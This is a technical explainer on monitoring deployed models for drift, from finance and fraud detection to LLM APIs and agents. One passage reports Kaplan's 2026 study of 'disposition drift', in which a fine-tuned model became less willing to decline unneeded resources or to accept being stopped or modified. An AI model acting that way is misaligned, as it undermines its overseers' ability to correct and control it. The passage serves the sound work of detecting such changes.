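In machine learning, a recurring concept is a relation that disappears and later returns. Methods for handling recurring concepts store old models so that the system does not have to relearn the relation. FLORA3, which Widmer and Kubat described in 1996, saves descriptions of past concepts and re-examines them when the data seem to have changed. Learn++.NSE, published by Elwell and Polikar in 2011, trains a new classifier on each batch of data, keeps the old ones and gives the most weight to those that have recently been accurate. The Recurring Concept Drifts framework, which Gonçalves and Barros published in 2013, stores a sample of data with each classifier. After a drift alarm, it compares new data with the stored samples and reuses a classifier if its sample matches.

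These methods can add a model when no stored one fits, while a standard hidden Markov model has a fixed number of regimes. But the hidden Markov model estimates how long regimes last and how likely each switch is, which helps it ignore brief disturbances.

For the fraud team, the choice of method depends on how quickly outcomes arrive. If the ordinary model has a 10% error rate during the Black Friday period and a stored holiday model has 5%, a single day's 1,000 outcomes would be enough to show that the holiday model is better. But those outcomes take six weeks to arrive, by which time the period is over. Matching the inputs is faster, but it works only if holiday payments look different from ordinary ones. Since the dates of the holiday period are known in advance, the team can simply use the calendar to decide when to switch models.

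### Where regime models fail as monitors

The filter has no fitted state for a new regime. Its probabilities always add up to 100% across the regimes it already contains, so it must assign new conditions to one of them. If competitors remove a strategy's alpha while the market stays calm, the volatility filter will give the calm regime a high probability, and the trader may take that as a sign that the strategy still works.

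The filter calculates how probable each observation was under all its regimes combined, and a run of very low values suggests that none of them fits. This check would catch a series of 7% losses but not the disappearance of alpha, because the returns afterwards look ordinary. Refitting the model is also a slow way to pick up a change. *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Asset-Specific Regime Forecasts* (2024) updates its jump model twice a year on 11 years of data, so a few weeks of new conditions would have little influence on the fit.

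The opposite mistake is to retire a model just because the regime has changed. The learned relation may still hold, as it apparently did for the chest X-ray model whose average AUC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived. Shu and colleagues suggest applying their method to a strategy's own returns to decide when to run the strategy. This comes closer to measuring whether the strategy works, but a change in its average return would still take a long time to detect. A team with stored outcomes can instead check how the model performed in earlier periods of the same regime. If there were no such periods, the team can audit new cases.

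## Finding the cause of an alarm

The monitors described so far can detect a change without identifying its cause. Four possible causes are worth checking in this order:

1. a fault in the data feed or the software
2. a change to the model or its settings
3. a general worsening of conditions, which would hurt any similar model
4. a failure of the learned regularity itself

The early checks are quick because an engineer can compare stored records within hours, whereas testing a regularity requires waiting for new outcomes. They also help prevent mistakes in the later checks, since a broken data feed can produce the same symptoms as any of the other causes. A regularity that has stopped holding, however, cannot change what a program returns for a stored input.

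### Faults in the data feed

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from counts of their recent activity. If the step that matches users to their activity records fails, the pipeline fills in zeros for people who still listen every day. Users recorded as inactive then become less likely to leave than before, so the data seem to show a concept shift, even though truly inactive users are as likely to leave as ever.

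The paper simulated this fault for a random half of users and, separately, a real fall in activity. It then estimated the model's F1 score without using new outcomes. Importance weighting, which assumes that the population has changed, had an average error of 0.01 when activity had really fallen and 0.16 when the matching had failed. A method that assumes a recording fault had an average error of 0.41 when activity had really fallen and 0.05 when the matching had failed. Assuming that the score had not changed gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09 in the same two cases, so a wrong guess about the cause produced a larger error than ignoring the shift.

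An engineer can usually find the cause of an alarm in the pipeline's own records, which include the number of unmatched users, the time of each table's last update and the share of blank fields. But the size of a fault is a poor guide to its harm, because losing a whole group of columns may hardly matter, while a short delay in one important input may do real damage.

A team can measure how much harm a data fault does by reproducing it in stored cases with known outcomes. Suppose the fraud classifier's error rate has risen from 5% to 10%, and the team finds that the field for past purchases is blank in 30% of live payments. The team blanks that field in 30% of the stored payments, and the error rate across all the stored payments rises from 5% to 6%. The fault then explains about a fifth of the increase, so the team has to keep looking for other causes. If the mix of payments has also changed,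 the team should first reweight the stored cases to match the new mix, because a fault that is harmless in one population can be damaging in another.

### Replaying stored inputs

The next check is to run old inputs through the system again. If the outputs differ from the original ones, the system has changed, whether or not the world has changed too.

For the fraud classifier, the team can store 1,000 raw payment records, the features calculated from them and the resulting scores, then replay the records after an alarm. If the replay produces different features, the fault is in the data processing. If the features match but the scores don't, somebody has changed the model or its settings. If everything matches, the cause is either in the world or in an earlier part of the feed, which the replay doesn't test.

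This check is harder for language models because their output is usually partly random. Even the underlying word probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. The team therefore needs a statistical test rather than an exact match.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap test for whether a model behind an API has changed. They send the model the single letter "x" and request one token of output (a word or part of a word), along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log-probability over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. On small, deliberate changes to open models, the test distinguished altered models from originals with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for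 a test that asked 100 algebra questions. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with the single letter and $332 with the algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Most were on endpoints serving models with openly available weights, where users might expect the most stability. The method can't tell a new model from new hardware, and the researchers had no record of actual changes to check their results against. They asked four providers about earlier cases. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

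Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return log-probabilities. For the others, they look for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. With the randomness setting at zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and a small change to the model is enough to make it return the same one every time. Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that in January 2026 the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

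A company that rents its model from such a provider could therefore see its error rate change overnight for a reason it couldn't find by studying its own data. A replay alarm doesn't show whether the answers have become worse. To measure that, the company needs a larger set of stored questions with scored answers.

### Changes in a model's disposition

Some of those questions can test behaviour rather than accuracy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines disposition as a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Fine-tuning a model for one task can change these tendencies in unrelated areas.

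Kaplan wrote 30 questions testing whether a model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require, and 30 testing whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. A further 35 questions were harmful requests. Another language model classified the replies. Kaplan asked each model every question twice to measure how much the results vary by chance. On the questions about resources, the share of acceptable replies typically differed by about 3 percentage points between a model's two samples. The smallest drift these 30 questions could reliably detect ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions.

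Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful. Its share of acceptable replies about resources fell by 1.2 points relative to a version trained only on correct advice, too little to detect. With reasoning switched off, it fell by 30 points. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a replay should cover every setting the model may run in. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately in small models, and it is not known how often routine updates to large commercial models cause similar drift.

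### Two episodes at Anthropic

Anthropic has published accounts of two periods when its products became worse for reasons unrelated to changes in the world. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) covers August and September 2025. The other account, mentioned earlier, covers March and April 2026.

| What changed | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for longer inputs | August 5, 2025 | September 4 to 18 | Worse answers for 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
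| A server setting disrupted the choice of tokens | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
| New code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token | August 25 to 26, 2025 | September 4 to 12 | Inconsistent errors, confirmed in the Haiku 3.5 model |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Less capable answers |
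| A bug cleared old reasoning on every turn | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| New instructions limited the length of answers | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers greatly increased the number of misdirected requests. Complaints rose sharply that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

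Averages can hide a fault of this kind. Suppose 5% of normal answers fail and 50% of misdirected ones do (these numbers are invented). If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall failure rate rises only from 5% to 5.4%. Splitting the results by server would give about 50 times as much evidence from the same requests, but watching many servers also adds chances for a false alarm.

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so a replay would have had to repeat each prompt many times. A workaround from December 2024 also hid the bug until engineers removed the workaround. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software against known answers. Anthropic's planned remedies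 relied mostly on more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live systems.

The causes in 2026 reached users for different reasons. Internal tests had shown that medium effort made answers slightly worse, but Anthropic judged the gain in speed worth it, and users disagreed. The bug that affected idle sessions passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find it. The length limits had caused no decline in weeks of testing. Engineers found their effect only by running a broader set of evaluations and removing the instructions line by line.

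Throughout the second episode, the API that other companies use to access Claude worked normally. Tracking log-probabilities through the API would have found nothing, because the faults were in the product built around the model. A useful replay has to run the product as users do, with the public version of the software, its default settings and some sessions left idle for an hour.

Both episodes also had several causes at once, so finding one cause was not a reason to stop looking. On September 9, 2025, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs as resolved. Three days later, the company added that one of them had affected another model, Opus 3.

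### Factor attribution and peer benchmarks

If the data feed is sound and the replay matches, the cause probably lies in the world. A trader then asks how much of the loss came from conditions that would have hurt any similar strategy. Factor attribution answers this with a regression:

return = alpha + β₁ × factor 1 + β₂ × factor 2 + … + residual

One common factor is value, the return on cheap shares minus the return on expensive ones. Suppose a strategy has a β of 0.8 to value and loses 6% in a year when value loses 10%. Value accounts for a loss of 8%, so the rest of the strategy earned 2%. The loss is therefore not evidence that the alpha has disappeared.

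Attribution removes only the factors that the analyst includes. Morgan Stanley Investment Management gives the example of two kinds of value fund, one holding companies that depend on the economic cycle and the other holding defensive ones. The funds also differ in the quality of the companies they own, and an analyst who leaves out this factor will mistake its effect for skill. A peer benchmark can capture shared influences that nobody has identified.

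Chang Liu's *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* sorts its strategies into seven groups, such as momentum and value. Each strategy's benchmark for a day is the average return of all the others in its group:

benchmark = sum of the other strategies' returns / (n − 1)

where n is the number of strategies in the group. This is called a leave-one-out benchmark. Including the strategy itself would make it look more like its peers than it is. In a group of five, its measured lead or lag would shrink by a fifth.

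Liu then tested how well backtests predicted the first year of live trading. Each extra percentage point of backtested return in the year before launch was associated with an extra 0.137 points of live return. This figure fell to 0.034 when Liu measured live returns relative to peers, and to 0.025 relative to Bloomberg market indices. Liu concludes that the backtests mainly reflected good conditions for each type of strategy rather than skill.

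The 75% may be an overestimate. Liu does not rescale the peer-relative returns to the usual 10% volatility, and this alone would halve the figure for strategies with 5% volatility. Controlling for the benchmark's return in the regression also left the raw figure almost unchanged. Liu takes this as a sign that the benchmark removes a real common factor rather than adding noise, but if shared conditions explained most of the figure, controlling for them should have reduced it. The weaker conclusion, that a strong backtest predicts little about live performance, holds with or without the benchmark.

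Broad groups also make weak benchmarks for monitoring, so a trader needs closer peers. Subtracting the peer average would remove little of the noise that delays an alarm, because that average explained only about 7% of the median strategy's daily variance.

### Morgan Stanley's checks on struggling managers

Morgan Stanley Investment Management selects closer peers in two stages. It first picks up to 40 fund managers whose factor exposures are most similar to those of the manager being evaluated. It then uses principal component analysis to find hidden common movements in returns, and keeps the half of the peers that share the most of these movements with the manager. It subtracts those movements from the manager's return and uses the remainder as its estimate of the manager's true alpha.

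After a CUSUM alarm, the firm keeps a manager only if the answer to each of three questions is yes:

1. Is the manager's true alpha positive, which means that the manager did better than most close peers?
2. Have the peers as a group beaten the broader universe of managers over the long run?
3. Did the peers do worse than that universe while the manager was struggling?

If the manager's peers were also doing badly, this suggests that the whole style was out of favour and may recover. If the peers were doing well, the firm expects the peers' luck to turn and hurt the manager further.

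The firm tested this on US and global equity managers with data from December 1993 to May 2020. All had a three-year record above the median before their performance deteriorated. CUSUM alarms alone correctly identified lasting underperformance, judged over the following three years, in 52.8% of cases. With the peer checks, accuracy was 59.5%. Managers who passed all three checks recovered in 62.1% of cases, compared with 40.7% for those who passed only the first two.

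The firm tested its own method, and no independent party has evaluated it. The published rates imply that about a quarter of the managers with an alarm passed all three checks. The firm gives no error margins and does not report whether it designed the checks before seeing these data. Managers who "recovered" were not necessarily skilled, because an alarm follows a bad run and many managers will do better afterwards by chance alone. Even if the published rates are accurate, the peer checks add only about seven correct decisions in every hundred.

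Shared losses also have two possible causes. Conditions may be temporarily bad for everyone, or so many competitors may have copied the idea that it is no longer profitable for anyone. Asking about long-run performance helps only a little in telling these apart, since a group can have an excellent 20-year record and still have lost its alpha last year.

### Reference models for an AI system

The fraud team has no public table of competitors' results, but it can compare its model with others that it runs on the same payments. One could be a simple rule based on the amount and the country, and another could be last year's classifier. Running them carries little risk because nobody acts on their decisions.

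A simple rule can serve as a reference model for a deployed payment classifier. If the classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 8% and the rule's rises from 12% to 15%, the payments have probably become harder to judge. If the rule's error rate stays at 12%, the problem is specific to the classifier or to inputs that only the classifier uses. The reference model needs its own data feed where possible, because a fault in a shared feed can affect both models. Models that learned the same relation can also fail together when it stops holding.

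A team running a chatbot can send the same questions to another company's model. If both models' scores fall, the questions may have become harder, or the model that grades the answers may have changed. The team can rule out a change in the grading model by having it regrade a stored set of old answers.

Breaking results down by subgroup also narrows the search, because a fault limited to one country or app version suggests a local cause. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether performance has changed substantially in any subgroup, then looks for shifts in particular variables that explain the pattern. When outcomes are missing, *ShapShift* (2026) divides a change in the model's predictions among subgroups defined by a decision tree's splits. This can show where predictions changed, but not whether they became less accurate. Testing many subgroups requires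 the same kind of correction as testing many features.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Once a team has some new outcomes, it can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The inputs could have changed, if Maryland has more people whose employment is hard to predict, or the relation could have changed, if people with the same characteristics have different chances of a job there.

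The relation can be compared only for kinds of people found in both states. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared population, in which each kind of case has a weight proportional to

p × q / (p + q)

where p is its share of the old data and q its share of the new. They then split the increase in error into three parts:

1. the model's error on the shared population minus its error on the old data, both under the old relation
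2. the error on the shared population under the new relation minus the error under the old one
3. the error on the new data minus the error on the shared population, both under the new relation

In the three-group fraud example, suppose 10 percentage points of payments have moved from group A to group C, and the fraudsters' trick has also doubled the error rate in group C. Together these changes raise the total error rate from 6.5% to 14.3%. The shared population is 45% A, 30% B and 24% C. Its error rate is 7.3% under the old relation and 12.2% under the new one.

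| Source of the increase | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Inputs, from the old mix to the shared one | 0.8 |
| Changed relation | 4.9 |
| Inputs, from the shared mix to the live one | 2.1 |
| Total | 7.8 |

With 500 audited live payments and a large set of old ones, the figure for the changed relation would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the team could be confident that the relation had changed. The exact split depends partly on the order in which the team applies the two changes. If it applied the new mix first, the changed relation would account for 6.0 points, because the trick does more damage when group C is larger.

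For real data with many inputs, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and calculate the weights from its probabilities. The method needs enough new outcomes to evaluate a model, but fewer than it would take to train one. A large first part suggests refitting the model with more weight on the kinds of cases that have become common, and a large third part suggests collecting more examples of cases that were rare in training. If the relation has changed, the team may need newly labelled data or additional inputs. In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) turns the same distinction into a sequence of checks for people who validate risk models.

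A broken data feed would make all of these calculations misleading. In the music-streaming example, the decomposition would wrongly indicate that the relation between activity and leaving had changed, and the service might retrain its model on the faulty zeros.

If the relation has changed, the team needs to know whether there is a new one to learn. It can train a simple model on half of the recent cases with known outcomes and compare it with the deployed model on the other half. If the new model does clearly better, the inputs still predict fraud, but in a different way. If neither does well, the inputs may no longer contain enough information to predict fraud, though the new model could also do badly because it had too few cases to learn from.

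The fraud team can refit its model and test it again with a few thousand outcomes. A trader would need years of returns to do the same, so in the last step the trader mostly judges by elimination, after checking that the data are sound, the code hasn't changed, the factors don't explain the losses and close peers are still making money.

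## Environments that react to the model

After a team has ruled out faults, changes to the model and bad general conditions, the likely explanation for an alarm is that the learned regularity has failed. Sometimes the use of the model, or of others like it, caused that failure. This can happen in three ways:

| Reaction | Example from trading | Example from fraud or malware detection |
|---|---|---|
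| Competitors act on the same signal | Several funds buy the same underpriced shares and push up the price before any of them has bought much | Other banks adopt a similar filter, and the fraudsters they turn away bring unfamiliar methods to this bank |
| Opponents change their behaviour to evade the model | Traders notice that a fund always sells on the last day of the month, and sell just before it | Malware authors alter a program until scanners accept it |
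| The model's decisions alter or hide the outcomes | A fund's large order moves the price it was trying to predict | A bank blocks a payment and never learns whether it was fraudulent |

### Does competition explain alpha decay?

The common view is that competitors cause alpha decay by trading on the same patterns (arbitrage). McLean and Pontiff tested this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, using 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 published studies. On average, a portfolio based on one predictor earned 0.58% a month during the original study period. The return was 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

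A pattern that exists only by chance should stop working as soon as the original data end. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that overfitting can explain, and attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned of the research and traded on it. Other evidence supports this explanation. Returns after publication were lower for predictors that are cheap to trade on, and trading volume in the affected stocks rose. Each predictor's returns also became more correlated with those of other published predictors and less with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same investors had started trading on all the published ones.

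Falck and colleagues instead examined which strategies decayed most. Their measures of how easily competitors could exploit a strategy explained 11% of the variation in decay on their own, but almost none beyond what the year of publication and signs of overfitting already explained.

This is weaker evidence against competition than it seems, because the regression explains differences between strategies, not the average fall. If competitors took 30% of the profit from every published strategy, they would cause much of the average decay but none of the differences. Falck and colleagues also found that performance started to fall about a year and a half before publication, and suggest that it fell too fast for arbitrage to explain. But investors may have read drafts, which circulate at about that time. If they did, some of the 26% that McLean and Pontiff allow for overfitting is also due to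 competition.

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) compared 200 published predictors with mechanically generated accounting ratios. From 29,000 ratios, they kept those that had predicted returns in the same periods as the published predictors. After those periods, the published predictors kept 53% of their return and the mechanical ones 51%. Publishing a particular formula therefore seems to have little effect on how much its return falls. Competition could still contribute to the fall, because many of the ratios captured the same ideas as published research, so trading on the published versions would have eroded the ratios' returns too.

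The timing of the decay is more informative. Chen and colleagues picked the 20 groups of ratios that had predicted returns best up to 1980. Their average returns did not fall between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they were only 40% of their original size. Overfitting would have lowered returns straight after 1980, so a fall 24 years later suggests that the market changed. Chen and colleagues cite the rise of the internet and investors' learning from academic work as possible reasons.

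*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* tested for crowding by counting how many strategies of the same type had launched in the same year. This count had no direct effect on average decay, whether or not the study measured returns relative to peers. It did affect how well backtests predicted the first six months of live returns, which the study interprets as a short-lived effect of crowding. However, crowding should have made strong backtests less reliable, and the coefficients imply that an extra percentage point of backtested return went with about 0.3 points more live return in the most crowded group and 0.1 points less in the least crowded. The launch count is also a poor measure of crowding because it does not show how much money followed each strategy.

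Competition and overfitting probably both contribute to the decline in returns, though nobody has measured well how much each contributes. The distinction matters for monitoring because overfitting lowers returns from the first day of live trading, while competition can start at any time. A strategy that has matched its baseline for three years is unlikely to be badly overfitted, but competitors can still copy it.

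### Whether shared AI models speed up decay

If many funds use similar AI models trained on similar data, they may find the same signals and exhaust them sooner. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, give a formula for a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its excess return:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI trading. The extra decay from AI trading, δ, grows with the share of institutions that use AI and with the similarity of their signals. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months without AI. With 70% of institutions using AI and a similarity of 0.6, the half-life in their model is 18 months.

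According to the paper, each new adopter shortens the half-life at an increasing rate, but its formula implies that each one shortens it by less than the one before. If δ grows in proportion to adoption, the first 35% of institutions to adopt shorten the half-life by about 30 months, and the next 35% by only about 9.

The evidence is much weaker than the theory. Meng and Chen report that institutional portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, but they simulated these portfolios, calibrating them to the statistical properties of US regulatory filings. They also calibrated their simulated fund returns to a half-life that shrinks from about 60 months to 18, so the simulation cannot confirm that decline. Their count of AI-related terms in real filings rose more than fiftyfold, but institutions can write about AI more often without making the same trades. They outline a better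 test, which would compare funds that rely on text-based signals with other funds before and after the release of major language models.

*AlphaAgent* (Tang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models asked for trading signals tend to produce variants of well-known ones, which worsens crowding. Its system writes each signal's formula as a tree of operations, finds the largest part it shares with any formula in a library of known signals, and penalises the overlap. From 2021 to 2024, the system's signals earned 11.0% a year above the benchmark in Chinese stocks and 8.7% in US stocks after trading costs, with information ratios of 1.5 and 1.05. With four years of data, the standard error of each ratio is about 0.5.

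These returns do not show that crowding was the problem, because AlphaAgent also penalises complicated formulas and may have succeeded by reducing overfitting. A formula can look original and still select the same shares as an old one.

### Losses when crowded positions close together

Crowding can also cause sudden losses while the learned regularity still holds. In the week of August 6, 2007, several quantitative hedge funds that bought some shares and bet against others suffered unprecedented losses. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposes that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. Its sales pushed down the shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up the shares they had bet against. Those funds then lost money and came under pressure to reduce their own positions.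 *Short Interest Crowding and Liquidity Crisis* quotes Khandani and Lo on the "general lack of awareness" of how crowded these strategies had become.

Their explanation is a hypothesis based on hedge-fund data and simulated strategies, because the funds' trades were private. In a later paper with the same main title, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated a fast market-making strategy that lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after. The simulated returns of five stock-picking factors suggest a longer disturbance, from July until the end of the year.

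A milder episode occurred in summer 2025. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that quantitative equity managers lost 4.2% between June and late July. MSCI found unusual correlations between factor returns and considers them "plausibly linked" to funds closing crowded positions. Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs also linked losses to funds leaving crowded trades, especially bets against particular stocks. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that funds recovered about 30% of their July losses in the last week of the month.

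Crowded trades hurt such funds again in 2026. Mackenzie and Cooper report in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* that the year-to-date return of systematic managers fell from 14.4% on June 22 to 10.8% in early July. These accounts rely mostly on estimates by banks that serve hedge funds, and the banks do not publish the positions behind their estimates.

A drawdown limit works badly in such an episode. Closing a position at the limit makes the loss permanent and adds to the selling that caused it. If close peers are losing money on the same days and no news explains the price moves, forced selling is a more likely cause than a sudden end to the alpha. A fund can wait only if it can survive further losses, so it has to limit its borrowing before the episode begins.

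### Opponents who adapt

Fraudsters and malware authors can defeat a classifier without understanding how it works, by repeating and copying methods that succeed and abandoning those that fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of fraud attempts use an old method and 5% use a new one, and that the classifier catches 95% of the old kind but only 20% of the new. Each month, a fifth of attempts come from people who copy a random success from the month before, and the rest have the same mix of methods as the previous month's attempts.

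| Month | Attempts using the new method | Fraud attempts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 13% | 15% |
| 3 | 25% | 24% |
| 4 | 37% | 32% |
| 5 | 47% | 40% |
| 6 | 57% | 47% |

The classifier and its success rate against each method have not changed. If the new method uses ordinary-looking payments, the inputs as a whole may hardly change either.

The time-ordered tests of internet-traffic classifiers and fraud models described earlier show that security-related classifiers get worse. However, stored records only show how opponents such as fraudsters behaved towards the system in use at the time, not how they will react to a new model. A silent trial has the same limitation, because the new model's scores do not yet block anyone. The team should therefore audit more cases in the first months after the model starts making decisions.

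Backtests also leave out this kind of reaction. Past prices formed without the strategy's orders, so a backtest provides little evidence of how other traders will respond to a large fund that trades on a predictable schedule.

### Decisions that change or hide the outcome

In performative prediction, a model's predictions influence the outcomes it predicts. Meng and Chen credit Perdomo and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2020. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data generated while it is in use gives the same model.

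Retraining may never reach such a point. Suppose 80% of payments of a certain kind are fraudulent, and the bank phones the cardholder whenever the model's score is above 50%. The calls stop half the frauds. The records then show fraud in only 40% of these payments, so the retrained model scores them at 40%. The bank stops calling, recorded fraud returns to 80%, and the next retraining raises the score again. A monitor would report poor calibration after every switch, even though the fraudsters never changed their behaviour.

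Trading on a successful signal weakens the pattern in the data later used for retraining. In Meng and Chen's model, a system retrained on prices already affected by AI trading estimates the relation between signal and return at θ/(θ + δ) of its natural strength, which is 31% with the values that give an 18-month half-life. If other funds then stopped trading on the signal, the relation would be about three times as strong as the retrained model assumes.

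Selective labels arise when decisions determine which outcomes become known. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 suspicious payments are fraudulent. The classifier blocks 175 of the fraudulent payments and 25 honest ones, so it makes 50 errors, an error rate of 5%. The bank learns outcomes only for the 800 approved payments, of which 25 are fraudulent, so it observes an error rate of 3.1%.

A fault then makes the classifier much too strict. It blocks 188 frauds and 212 honest payments, which raises its true error rate to 22.4%. But only 12 of the 600 approved payments are fraudulent, so a monitor of approved payments would show the error rate falling to 2%.

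Retraining a fraud model on approved payments alone can lead it to approve frauds that the old model blocked. Those frauds are missing from the new training data, and the few similar payments that remain are mostly legitimate, so the new model may learn that such payments are safe.

### Monitoring when others react

A trader can look for crowding before it causes losses, but returns alone are a poor guide. In *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, Lee (2026) tested a signal based on how far a factor's recent Sharpe ratio had fallen below a fitted decay curve. An earlier version of the paper interpreted this gap as crowding, but the revision shows that a similar signal can appear to predict crashes in purely random data. If a "crash" is a month in the worst 10%, crashes in this data are 1.6 times as common in months when the 36-month Sharpe ratio is negative as in other months,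 but only because the ratio includes the crash month itself. The signal does not predict crashes in the following month.

Adding the signal to a simple model made crash forecasts slightly worse on US data from 2015 to 2024. Results from other regions varied with the scoring rule and how Lee set up the comparison. All 48 intervals for the difference in forecast quality included zero.

Measures based on positions track crowding more directly. A trader can track how many other funds hold the same shares and how heavily investors are betting against the shares the strategy sells short. The US filings that Meng and Chen used as a guide cover only shares that institutions own, so they would not show the crowded short positions blamed for the 2025 losses.

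A rise in the correlation between the strategy's daily returns and those of popular strategies is another possible warning. Over 60 trading days, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.13, so a rise from 0 to 0.4 would be noticeable within three months, whereas detecting a loss of alpha from returns takes years. A rise in correlation does not prove that the alpha is fading, but it is a good reason to hold a smaller position.

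Skipping or delaying the model's action in randomly chosen cases shows what would have happened without it. The overly strict classifier would have been revealed by letting through a random share of the payments it wanted to block, as described earlier. In the phone-call example, the bank could skip the call for a random 5% of high-scoring payments. Fraud would stay at 80% in that group and fall to 40% among the rest, which would confirm that the model was right and that the calls worked. A fund can similarly delay a random half of its orders by an hour to measure how much its trading moves prices. If the effect is 0.05% and hourly price changes have a standard deviation of 1%, the fund needs about 6,400 orders for the effect to equal two standard errors.

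Random selection also makes a monitor hard to evade. If the bank reviews every device that sends more than 20 payments a day, fraudsters can learn the limit and send 19. If it audits a random 2% of all payments, changing how a payment looks doesn't affect its chance of selection, so fraudsters can lower their chance of being audited only by making fewer fraudulent payments. A gang that makes 50 fraudulent payments has a 64% chance that at least one is audited, and with 200 payments the chance is 98%.

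Auditing a selection of payments works only if fraudsters cannot tell which ones the bank has selected and cannot influence the result. The bank should process audited payments at the same speed as others and confirm them with the cardholder through contact details it held well before the payment. A phone number added just before the payment might belong to the fraudster.

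## Monitoring language models and agents

The fraud classifier gives one answer per payment, which is either right or wrong. A language model writes text, and an agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks) takes a long sequence of actions. Suppose a shop runs an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, issues refunds and writes replies. Two different replies can both be good, so the shop can't score them against a single correct answer. If the agent refunds the wrong order, the shop may find out only when it closes its books weeks later.

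The agent can also change in many ways, such as becoming ruder, more generous or more repetitive, and a monitor for one change would miss the others. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### A narrow measure or a broad one

To monitor text statistically, a team has to turn it into numbers. The team can ask one specific question about each text, such as whether a reply offers a refund, or it can compute an embedding of each text. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network produces, and similar texts get similar lists.

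A narrow measure is far more sensitive than a broad one if the change affects what it measures. Suppose an embedding has 384 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a change raises the average of one of them by 1. Monitoring that number alone gives evidence (D) of 0.5 per text. Monitoring the text's squared distance from the healthy average covers every direction, but random variation in the other 383 numbers obscures the change, so D falls to 0.00065 and detection takes nearly 800 times as many texts. Monitoring any other single number would never detect the change.

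A team can monitor many narrow questions separately and still detect a change quickly. In one of the datasets below, the share of restaurant reviews that mention the ambience rises from 52% to 88%. By the CUSUM formulas, monitoring that question alone, at one false alarm per 1,000 reviews, would detect the rise after about 16 reviews. Monitoring 1,000 such questions at the same overall false-alarm rate would increase the delay to about 39 reviews. But the team has to include the right question beforehand.

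### A monitor that learns what to look for

Zhou and colleagues, whose monitor for text and images is a form of e-detector, let the monitor work out the question as data arrive. For each new case, it goes through four steps:

1. **Guess.** Using only earlier cases, the bettor estimates when a change may have happened and trains a classifier to tell the cases before that date from those after it. The classifier gives any case a score f between 0 and 1, which should be high if the suspected change is real.
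2. **Compare.** The return r on the new case is its score minus the average score of the calibration set, a stored sample of healthy cases.
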